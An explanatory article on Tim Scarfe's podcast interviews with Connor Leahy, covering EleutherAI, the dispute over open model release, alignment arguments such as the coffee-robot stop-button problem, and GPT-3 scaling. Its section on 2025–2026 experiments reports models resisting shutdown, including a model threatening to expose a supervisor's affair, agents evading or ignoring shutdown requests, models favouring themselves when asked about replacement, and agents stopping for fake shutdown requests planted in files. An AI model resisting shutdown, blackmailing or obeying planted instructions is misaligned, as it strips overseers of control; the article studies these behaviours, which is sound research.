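# Tim Scarfe's interviews with Connor Leahy on AI alignment, EleutherAI and Conjecture

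## The podcast, its guest and their four conversations

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence, run by Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar. Its hosts recorded long conversations with Connor Leahy in November 2020 and December 2022. Leahy is a machine learning engineer who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build openly available language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. His main concern was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He believed that nobody had solved this problem, that AI would go wrong by default, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might come soon.

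Machine Learning Street Talk describes itself as "ridiculously technical" and strongly in favour of diversity of thought, "avoiding hype where possible". Scarfe and Duggar both hold doctorates, as does Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber who appeared regularly in the early years. The wide range of guests includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning; the neuroscientist Karl Friston; Walid Saba, who thinks that statistical models of text can never amount to understanding; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another persistent critic of deep learning. Saba and Marcus both contributed to one of the shows with Leahy.

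### Leahy before EleutherAI

Leahy first drew attention in 2019 by trying to replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced that February and trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for releasing only a much smaller version to the public. Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, set out to build the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training).

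Leahy (2019) estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took him about 200 hours and cost him only 600 to 800 euros. The computing would have been the costly part, but a Google research programme lent him a cluster of its specialised chips for free. He reckoned the cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's own machine. On 6 June he published the technical account and a long essay defending the model's release. He said he would put it online on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

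A week later Leahy had changed his mind. He explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which the forum LessWrong discussed under the same title, with long extracts. Three OpenAI employees had talked with him for an hour and left him better informed but unpersuaded. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument about precedent that hardly depended on the merits of GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers need to already be in the habit of delaying a release when a colleague raises a safety concern, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. Leahy still stood by most of his original case for release.

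His copy posed little threat. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports that it scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower is better, compared with 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for OpenAI's model. Leahy doubted that his version was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. One LessWrong commenter therefore called the decision purely symbolic, and suspected that friendly attention from high-status people had done much to persuade him. Another participant replied that the hour with OpenAI had not changed Leahy's mind. OpenAI later published the full model anyway, as the last step of a staged release (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

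### EleutherAI

By November 2020 Leahy was working for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and spending his spare time on a copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI let selected users send text to GPT-3 through a commercial service but did not give them the model itself.

The new project started as a joke. According to EleutherAI's first-year retrospective (2021), Leahy suggested building a model of this kind on a server of the chat service Discord, and another member answered "this but unironically". In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server, which they first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists, and few were academics. The group began with Google chips that Leahy could still use from his GPT-2 project, and EleutherAI says nobody expected to get very far.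 When Leahy first appeared on MLST, the group was four months old and had not yet published a dataset or a model.

OpenAI had not released the text on which it trained GPT-3, so EleutherAI first assembled its own collection, the Pile, which it released at the turn of the year. The Pile contained more than 800 gigabytes of text, mostly in English, with a larger share of scientific and technical writing than other such collections. Almost immediately afterwards, EleutherAI announced an arrangement with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, in which neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would supply the processors, and the volunteers would thank the company prominently, try to compress the finished model so that it would be cheaper to run, and publish its weights (the values of its parameters) for anyone to use.

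When EleutherAI started, the largest open model in the style of GPT-3 had 1.5 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The group released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021. GPT-J, with 6 billion, followed in June and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, was for a time the largest open-source language model, though it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI had written code that could train a model as large as GPT-3, but a global chip shortage delayed the work, and the group never trained one.

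Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders of EleutherAI in March 2023 to concentrate on Conjecture, the alignment company they had founded the year before. In his farewell statement, Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly and that alignment was "still far from being solved". At the same time, EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute under Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, with Leahy on its board. Most of its members had found that they could not keep up frontier research on top of a forty-hour working week.

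Today EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and counts more than 100 million downloads of its models. Some of its work is on safeguards that still hold after someone retrains an open model. Not all of its researchers have shared Leahy's outlook. In November 2024 Nora Belrose, then its head of interpretability (research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute), came on MLST and disputed the scenario in which a powerful AI pursues dangerous goals of its own.

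### The dispute over open release

EleutherAI's founders took the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, yet they were giving away a technology that might lead to it. People pointed this out to them many times. Spammers and propagandists could download an open model as easily as academics could. Publishing the code, data and results from training large models also helps others build stronger ones, which leaves less time to solve alignment.

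The group's fullest reply is EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, published by mid-2021. The essay argues that much safety research requires access to the model itself, because nobody can study a network's inner workings through a commercial service that only returns text, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also argues that GPT-3 had existed for a while without catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study, and researchers should study them before dangerous ones arrived. Leahy gave a personal version of this argument on The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 (*Transcript of Currents 033*). He said the phenomena he wanted to study for his own security research did not show up clearly in smaller models, and academics with little money could not train a large one.

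EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper revealed that the method was simple and that making the model bigger worked. After that, any organisation with enough money could follow, and several in the United States, China and South Korea did. The essay also assumes that a very small share of bad actors does nearly all the damage, and that these are the ones most able to build their own model. Early on, Leahy had similarly told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that such models would become a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one.

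However, the group would have kept private any model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do.

The 99% figure is a judgement that is not based on any measurement. The argument seems sound enough for governments and large companies, which did not need help from volunteers. It is less convincing about speed. According to the essay, if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, then just about anyone could. But Leahy said in 2022, on the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, that two years earlier only a few dozen people in the world, all at large corporations, had really known how to train such models. If so, EleutherAI made a scarce skill more common by learning it in public and publishing working code. However, Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook were also releasing training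 software in those years, and EleutherAI's models stayed well behind the best private ones, so the acceleration was probably small, though not zero.

Leahy did not claim to be certain. When Stefano Maffulli, who interviewed him for the Open Source Initiative, asked whether he was afraid of releasing such models, he answered "of course". He rejected both the idea that scientists have no obligations regarding the effects of their work and the idea that everything should be public. He said that most new technologies, such as electricity, had frightened people and then turned out well, but that nuclear weapons, which also involve electricity, call for quite different treatment. He was optimistic about language models of the size that existed then. He conceded that some downstream effects of EleutherAI "may not have been a good idea".

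One such effect came from within the MLST circle. In June 2022 Kilcher trained GPT-J further on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for hateful content, then set the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post there without telling the other users it was a bot. It reproduced the board's abuse fluently. This is a fair example of the harm EleutherAI had been prepared to accept, since it was unpleasant and cheap to produce but far from catastrophic.

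It is harder to see how the release policy fits with what Leahy had concluded in 2019. He maintained in 2022 that EleutherAI had always decided case by case, and by that standard he could consistently withhold GPT-2 and publish GPT-J. But he had withheld GPT-2 because he thought researchers should get used to deferring to one another's safety concerns, whatever the merits of the case. With EleutherAI, he heard the concerns, thought they were outweighed, and went ahead with the release.

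### The conversations and the surviving record

The first three conversations took place within one month, when GPT-3 was new and few people had access to it. The fourth took place two years later, just after ChatGPT was released. Duggar's name appears in the notes only for the second and third conversations.

| Date | Show | With Leahy | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2020 | "AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm" | Scarfe, Kilcher, Alex Stenlake | 2 h 5 min | Alignment, decision theory, GPT-3, the intelligence explosion |
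| 8 November 2020 | Show 29 | Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher | 1 h 50 min | GPT-3 and the writing of prompts, financial markets, alignment, utilitarianism |
| 28 November 2020 | Show 31 | Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher; separate interviews with Marcus and Saba | — | GPT-3 |
| December 2022 (released 2023) | Show 112 | Scarfe | — | Conjecture and alignment after ChatGPT |

All four conversations have show notes with timestamps, but full transcripts are hard to find. Alan D. Thompson, a writer on AI, archived a transcript of the first on his page *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*. Speech-recognition software produced it with a stated accuracy of more than 90%, which could still mean a thousand or more wrong words over two hours of talk.

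It is not always clear from the notes who made a claim. The notes for *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020) open with a paragraph that attributes several claims to Leahy, including that alignment is "philosophy with a deadline". Most of the headings listed below that paragraph name no speaker. The heading at one hour and seven minutes, "Large corporations are intelligent and have no stop function", might be Leahy's view, a host's, or a proposition that the panel went on to reject. The entry for show 29 in Machine Learning Street Talk's episode list is similar. One heading mentions Leahy's opinion on markets, but "Utilitarian philosophy and what does good look like?" could refer to remarks by any of the speakers.

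Leahy's interviews with other people at about the same time fill some of the gaps in the record of his reasoning. The Jim Rutt Show published a rough, unrevised transcript of its 2021 conversation with him, and the Open Source Initiative's interview with him dates from a few months before his return to MLST. Neither includes Scarfe's, Duggar's or Kilcher's replies to him.

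## 1 November 2020: why Leahy expected AI to go wrong by default

On the first show, Leahy's argument was partly about time. According to the notes for *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, he compared AGI to climate change, but with harder problems, a shorter deadline and worse consequences, and he thought nobody knew what to do about it. This is why he used the phrase "philosophy with a deadline". The world has managed without an answer while philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what counts as harm or as a good life, but someone who has to build the answer into a powerful machine cannot leave the question open.

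Leahy gave an example in 2021, when the podcast host Jim Rutt suggested that something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics might keep an AI safe. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, Leahy answered that almost any action might lead to somebody getting hurt, so a robot with a strict rule against harming people would immediately shut itself down. If the rule allows small risks, somebody has to decide how small. Somebody also has to decide whether a brain-dead patient or a simulated person counts as human under the rule.

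### The missing fire alarm

The "fire alarm" in the show's title comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy told Rutt that Yudkowsky's writing had influenced his thinking more than anyone else's. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to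 leave.

He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, and that people will always be able to explain away the signs that it is coming. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers.

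Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fire alarms do not work this way. She collected cases of people sitting through them, including a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was ringing. She thought people usually come to act on a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few individuals risk embarrassment early. She agreed that fear of embarrassment probably slows this process, and she had no firm view on whether AGI would have an alarm. Her objection weakens Yudkowsky's picture of a paralysed public more than it weakens Leahy's case, because Leahy needed only the claim that waiting for an agreed signal is a bad plan.

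### Intelligence, goals and means

The show notes include the questions "What is intelligence?", "Is intelligence a search problem?" and whether AI ethics is related to alignment. Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default*, another interviewer's notes on a conversation with Leahy, gives his definition of intelligence as the ability to win. He similarly told Rutt that it is the ability to solve problems and achieve goals.

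If intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, it does not determine which goals a system has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, a system clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be kind. But showing that a clever machine could have bad goals does not show how likely engineers are to build one, so Leahy needed further arguments to conclude that AI would go wrong by default.

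The most important of these was instrumental convergence, which he described to Rutt as a crux of his argument. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means, because money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost anything. Leahy expected most agents to do this unless somebody found a way to prevent it.

Rutt doubted that an AGI had to be an agent. Leahy replied with an example from an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a machine only answers questions and is rewarded in training for being right. The machine might learn to give advice that makes the world easier to predict, even advice that leads to nuclear war, because the aftermath would be highly predictable. The example shows that a system can have dangerous incentives without a body or an explicit plan, but it does not settle whether ordinary training would produce such long-range scheming.

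The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more general objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that staying switched on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. The argument is especially weak where it matters most, when the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe, because that would ruin many of its goals too. Convergence implies disaster only if one assumes that the agent gives human welfare little or no weight.

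This seems right, and it means that the argument needs more than instrumental convergence. However, Leahy would probably have accepted the point. He thought that nobody knew how to make a machine reliably care about human welfare, and that even a slight error in specifying a sufficiently powerful machine's goals could be disastrous.

### The stop button

Leahy's favourite illustration was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In his 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, he described it crashing through a wall, running over his cat and throwing his grandmother out of the way. When he tries to switch it off, it stops him because it cannot bring the coffee if it is off, even though it has no consciousness or will to live.

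Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else has any value. There is a 0.4 probability that its owner will switch it off on the way, and the time lost in disabling the button reduces the coffee's value by 0.05. The robot can expect 0.6 if it leaves the button alone and 0.95 if it disables it. Disabling the button is the better choice whenever the probability of a shutdown is above 0.05.

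An obvious remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down, but this works only if the reward is between 0.875 and 1. If the reward is higher, the robot does best to press the button itself, and nobody gets any coffee. If it is lower, the robot still does better by disabling the button. The safe range exists only because disabling the button reduces the reward the robot can expect, and it shifts with the circumstances. For example, if the reward is 0.9 and the robot learns that the coffee machine works only half the time, the coffee is now worth only 0.5 in expectation, so the robot switches itself off.

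Setting the reward at exactly 1 makes the robot indifferent to whether anybody presses the button, since it expects 1 either way. But it then has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would reduce the robot's reward by 0.01, the robot will leave it loose.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had set out what a better design would need to do to be corrigible, meaning ready to let people correct it or switch it off. In Thorstad's summary of their conditions, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops. The indifferent coffee robot tolerates shutdown but has no reason to repair broken safety measures.

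Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that attempts to solve the problem usually produced a robot that would either resist or "become suicidal", and that nobody knew the mathematics of one that would do neither. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a version of this dilemma. His 2024 theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers its prospects with the button pressed will reliably press it.

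Thorstad begins his reply with the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. An agent may likewise prefer in general to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks it to. The agent also learns from the request that a person thinks it is about to do damage.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in a model where the robot is unsure what its owner values. To adapt the coffee example, suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that its route is fine, which is worth 1, and a 0.4 chance that it is about to hit the cat, which is worth −3. Carrying on regardless has an expected value of −0.6, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the owner will press the button only when the cat is in danger, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.6, so the robot has an incentive to keep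 the button working.

This answers Leahy's example, but only for a robot that is uncertain in the right way, trusts its owner's judgement and cares about what the owner values. A robot that is sure it should fetch coffee learns nothing from the request. Thorstad says pessimists need to justify assuming that future systems will be so indifferent to people. That is fair, but optimists also need to justify the opposite assumption.

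Another approach is to train agents not to prefer running longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. They rewarded the agents for having no preference between short and long games, and for collecting as many coins as they could within a game of either length. The agents learned both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent will choose the longer game only half the time, however many more coins it offers. There has been some progress on the stop button since 2020, but this method makes agents less useful, and it was demonstrated in a toy world.

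### Utility functions and Dutch books

The calculations above give the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that its preferences amount to maximising that number. According to a heading in the show notes, humans do not have a coherent utility function. This matters for alignment because engineers could otherwise at least hope to discover that function and copy it into a machine.

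Later in the show the panel discussed Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose somebody believes there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it does not. She spends $1.20 on the two tickets and collects exactly one dollar, whatever the weather. Incoherent preferences lose a person money in a similar way. Someone who has juice, and who prefers coffee to juice, tea to coffee and juice to tea, will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps she has her juice again and has lost three cents.

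People have preferences like these at least sometimes. An engineer who wants a machine to maximise what people want must therefore decide which of their conflicting wishes should take priority, which is again a philosophical question. A capable machine would also have some reason to become more coherent than its makers in order to avoid such losses.

Even a coherent agent needs a theory of how to choose well, and the panel discussed Newcomb's paradox, a famous puzzle about this. A very reliable predictor presents you with two boxes. One contains a thousand dollars, and the other is closed and contains a million dollars only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you an extra thousand dollars, yet people who take only the closed box end up far richer. Few humans will ever meet such a predictor, but a computer program might, because anyone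 with a copy can run it in advance and see what it does.

The weak point is the step from these puzzles to real machines. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject the axioms behind utility theory, including the rule that preferences must not be circular, and that others doubt goal maximisation is a good description of artificial agents. It is not obvious what a language model maximises when it answers a question. But Leahy's stop-button argument doesn't depend on the full theory, only on a machine that fairly steadily prefers finishing a task to stopping.

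### Objectives, training and corporations

Even if engineers agreed on what the machine should do, they would still have to express it as a training objective, which is the problem of outer alignment. Leahy gave Rutt the example of the food industry, which he took from a Twitter user called Roko. Society rewarded companies for producing food that people want to eat, and the companies became so good at it that much of the Western world is overweight. Nobody had asked for unhealthy food, but adding sugar was an efficient way to meet the objective.

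Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. It may fail through mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal different from the training objective. In the show notes, this topic appears beside the phrase "humans are misaligned AI", which alludes to a standard analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex, food and company, and who use contraception.

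Some researchers have tried to work out how often to expect such a mismatch by counting possible sets of goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that leads to perfect behaviour on the training examples. They then considered an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to states it has never seen. For every set of goals that favours shutting down, there is another that fits the training equally well but favours some other state, to which the agent can keep returning. If there are many such states, and the agent gives enough weight to the distant future, only a small minority of the possible sets of goals favour shutdown.

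Nora Belrose criticised this style of argument when she came on MLST in November 2024. According to the show, she questioned whether claims about existential risk could rest on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. In an essay earlier that year, she and Quintin Pope had argued that the same counting would wrongly predict that neural networks are useless on new examples, because far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it.

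Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar, using the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal the albino snake either, even though it is new to her and she could do many things with it besides walk away. Modern networks also learn general features and apply them to new cases.

These objections seem decisive against treating all possible goals as equally likely, but they do not show that training will favour the right ones. A network may generalise smoothly from its examples to something its makers did not intend, as the evolutionary analogy suggests, and the food companies went wrong even though their goals were not drawn at random. Leahy's argument is stronger without the assumption of equal likelihood, but it no longer gives even a rough probability.

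The next item in the notes is the unattributed heading about corporations that "have no stop function", but Leahy held similar views. His conversation with Inverted Passion covered the topic "Corporations are proto-AGI". *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* lists a January 2021 interview with a section titled "We already have a superintelligence: The Economy". In 2022 he told the Open Source Initiative that companies already break the law in pursuit of profit, and asked listeners to imagine one a thousand times smarter than any human.

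The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on science fiction. A company can do harm without malice by pursuing a badly chosen target. But companies have something like a stop function, because courts can dissolve them, creditors can bankrupt them, and employees can refuse orders. People have also lived with them for centuries. Leahy answered in the interview with Rutt that societies regulate by trial and error, which works only if they survive the first error. The comparison therefore supports his claim that goals go wrong easily, but not his claim that the results would be irreversible.

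### Shutdown experiments in 2025 and 2026

In November 2020 this was all theoretical. Researchers have since tested whether language models resist shutdown, and the results only partly fit Leahy's mechanism.

In the best-known case, in 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This looks like the coffee robot stopping its owner's hand, although the experimenters had written both the planned shutdown and the means of resisting it into the story.

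Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic test, which Thorstad summarises. They gave thirteen models mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

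The resistance resembles Leahy's mechanism, since shutdown would have left a task unfinished, but the models seem to have been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. That is a different and more tractable problem. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. A robot that cared only about finishing its task would not have become more cooperative on hearing this.

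*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency instead. It asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models playing the system in use cited switching costs that they dismissed when playing the replacement.

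Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation, but it seems more likely that the models were arguing for whichever side they had been assigned. They had no unfinished task to protect, and they argued just as readily for a system that was not yet running. Defending any assigned side would be a bad trait in an adviser, but it is not instrumental convergence.

A test from October 2026 comes closest to the coffee robot. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, and into sessions with real software developers. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, 63,000 trials in all. The models could check whether a request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems),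 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Some of the explanations resembled Leahy's kitchen example. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In between a quarter and a third of all failures, the model said the task was important or nearly finished. These cases made up roughly 1% of trials on Terminal-Bench and half a percent or less elsewhere. A stated reason may not be the real cause, and in many failures the model gave no reason. Most of the disobedient agents on the two benchmarks just kept working, which is milder than disabling a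 button.

The tendency Leahy described does exist in current models, but it is uncommon when the request is clear and the model can verify it. When the model could not verify the request, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in the files that agents were reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly always obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. The coffee robot example does not include the problem of telling real requests from fake ones, because only the robot's owner reaches for its button.

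## November 2020: whether GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence

The urgency of Leahy's case depended on how close AGI was, and in November 2020 that debate was largely about GPT-3. All three MLST shows that month discussed it. Leahy thought the model showed a route to general intelligence, while Marcus and Saba, who joined him on the third show, thought its makers were taking the wrong approach.

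### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but users could set it other tasks in the prompt, the text they gave it to continue. Someone who wanted a translation could write a few English sentences with their French versions, then add a new English sentence and leave the French blank for GPT-3 to fill in. This did not change GPT-3's parameters. The prompt and the answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens. Scarfe and Kilcher had discussed this ability in June, in the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *OpenAI GPT-3*.

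GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and differed mainly in being more than a hundred times larger. This renewed interest in the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks, with more data and computation, will be enough to reach general intelligence or get most of the way there.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues had measured the effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They used the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. (It is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability.) For a model with N parameters and plenty of training text, they found that the loss was close to

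L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 10% to about 20%. Kaplan's largest model was only about as big as GPT-2, so GPT-3 tested whether the trend continued at much larger sizes, and it roughly did.

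Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 that this regularity was the most interesting thing about GPT-3 to him. He also concluded from OpenAI's papers that extra computing power was often better used to train a larger model than to train on more text. That turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on far more text than usual, and it outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation.

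A formula for loss does not predict what a model will be able to do. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), shows this with results on addition. A version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than one in ten of the longer ones. The full model, given examples, got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. Yet the formula predicts a fall in loss of only 18% between those two sizes.

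Steady improvement can look like a sudden leap partly because a long answer is correct only if every step is. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete ten steps about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete all ten in about 60% of attempts.

Leahy made a similar point in January 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*. He described the smooth curve as the sum of a huge number of S-shaped curves, each for a task that models learn fairly abruptly, and said no theory predicts the size at which a model will learn a given task. This is a good reason neither to be reassured by a smooth curve nor to assume that general intelligence lies further along it.

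### Why Leahy changed his mind

Leahy had not always believed in this approach. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* reproduces the notes for the first show, which include the heading "Connor thought DL was dead in 2017". DL is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

A listener's paraphrase of another podcast conversation, *Common Deep Learning Critique “It’s just memorization”*, gives Leahy's reason for changing his mind. He had believed that bigger models only memorised more. Then he read that GPT-3 had wide knowledge of obscure topics even though it had been trained on most of its text no more than once. He concluded that it could learn a whole concept from a single encounter, as an adult can learn a new word, and that it must have learned how to learn during training.

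The inference is shaky because many facts appear repeatedly on the internet, so a model can meet them many times in one pass through the text. Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-3 went through Wikipedia more than three times in training. A better argument against pure memorisation is that GPT-3 is too small to store a response to every possible prompt. It has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table covering every prompt of 2,048 tokens would need more than 10^9,600 rows. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it has to use some kind of general rule for nearly all of those prompts, though the rule may be shallow.

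Leahy was most impressed that GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had designed it for. He told Rutt that he had needed elaborate prompts to get a list of video game character names from GPT-2, while GPT-3 would usually produce one if he just described the game and asked.

### Is pattern matching enough?

According to the notes for the third show, *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, Leahy claimed that "pattern matching is Turing complete". A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rules that only find a pattern and replace it with another are enough for this. For example, three such rules can sort the letters a, b and c into alphabetical order: replace "ba" with "ab", "ca" with "ac", and "cb" with "bc". Starting from "cba", they produce "bca", then "bac", then "abc".

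So saying that GPT-3 "only" matches patterns is a poor objection. But the rules above work because something keeps applying them until nothing is left to replace. Sorting ten numbers in reverse order by swapping neighbours takes 45 swaps, and sorting a hundred takes 4,950. GPT-3 passes every token through the same 96 layers, however hard the question is. If it has to answer at once, some problems will always need more sequential steps than it can perform.

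GPT-3 can partly get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text it is continuing. Its 2,048-token window then becomes the limit, much as memory limits a real computer. Leahy told Rutt that he expected a breakthrough that would give such models a longer memory, perhaps a kind of scratch pad.

Turing completeness also concerns what the right set of rules could do, and does not guarantee that training will find those rules. Leahy's claim refutes the argument that a pattern matcher cannot reason even in principle, but experiments were needed to show whether GPT-3 did reason.

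### The objections

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published experiments in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in August 2020. One of their prompts was a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who accidentally adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but not how the world works.

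Leahy's general answer to such examples was that GPT-3 had learned to continue a text as people on the internet might, not to give the best answer it could. He told Rutt about two friends who got noticeably better translations from GPT-3 by writing that a "masterful" translator had produced them. On this view, the juice story went wrong because stories that dwell on whether a drink smells odd are often about poison. Prompt writing came up at length in Show 29, and it mattered because a failure might show that the model lacked an ability, or only that somebody had written a bad prompt, though this reasoning can excuse almost any failure.

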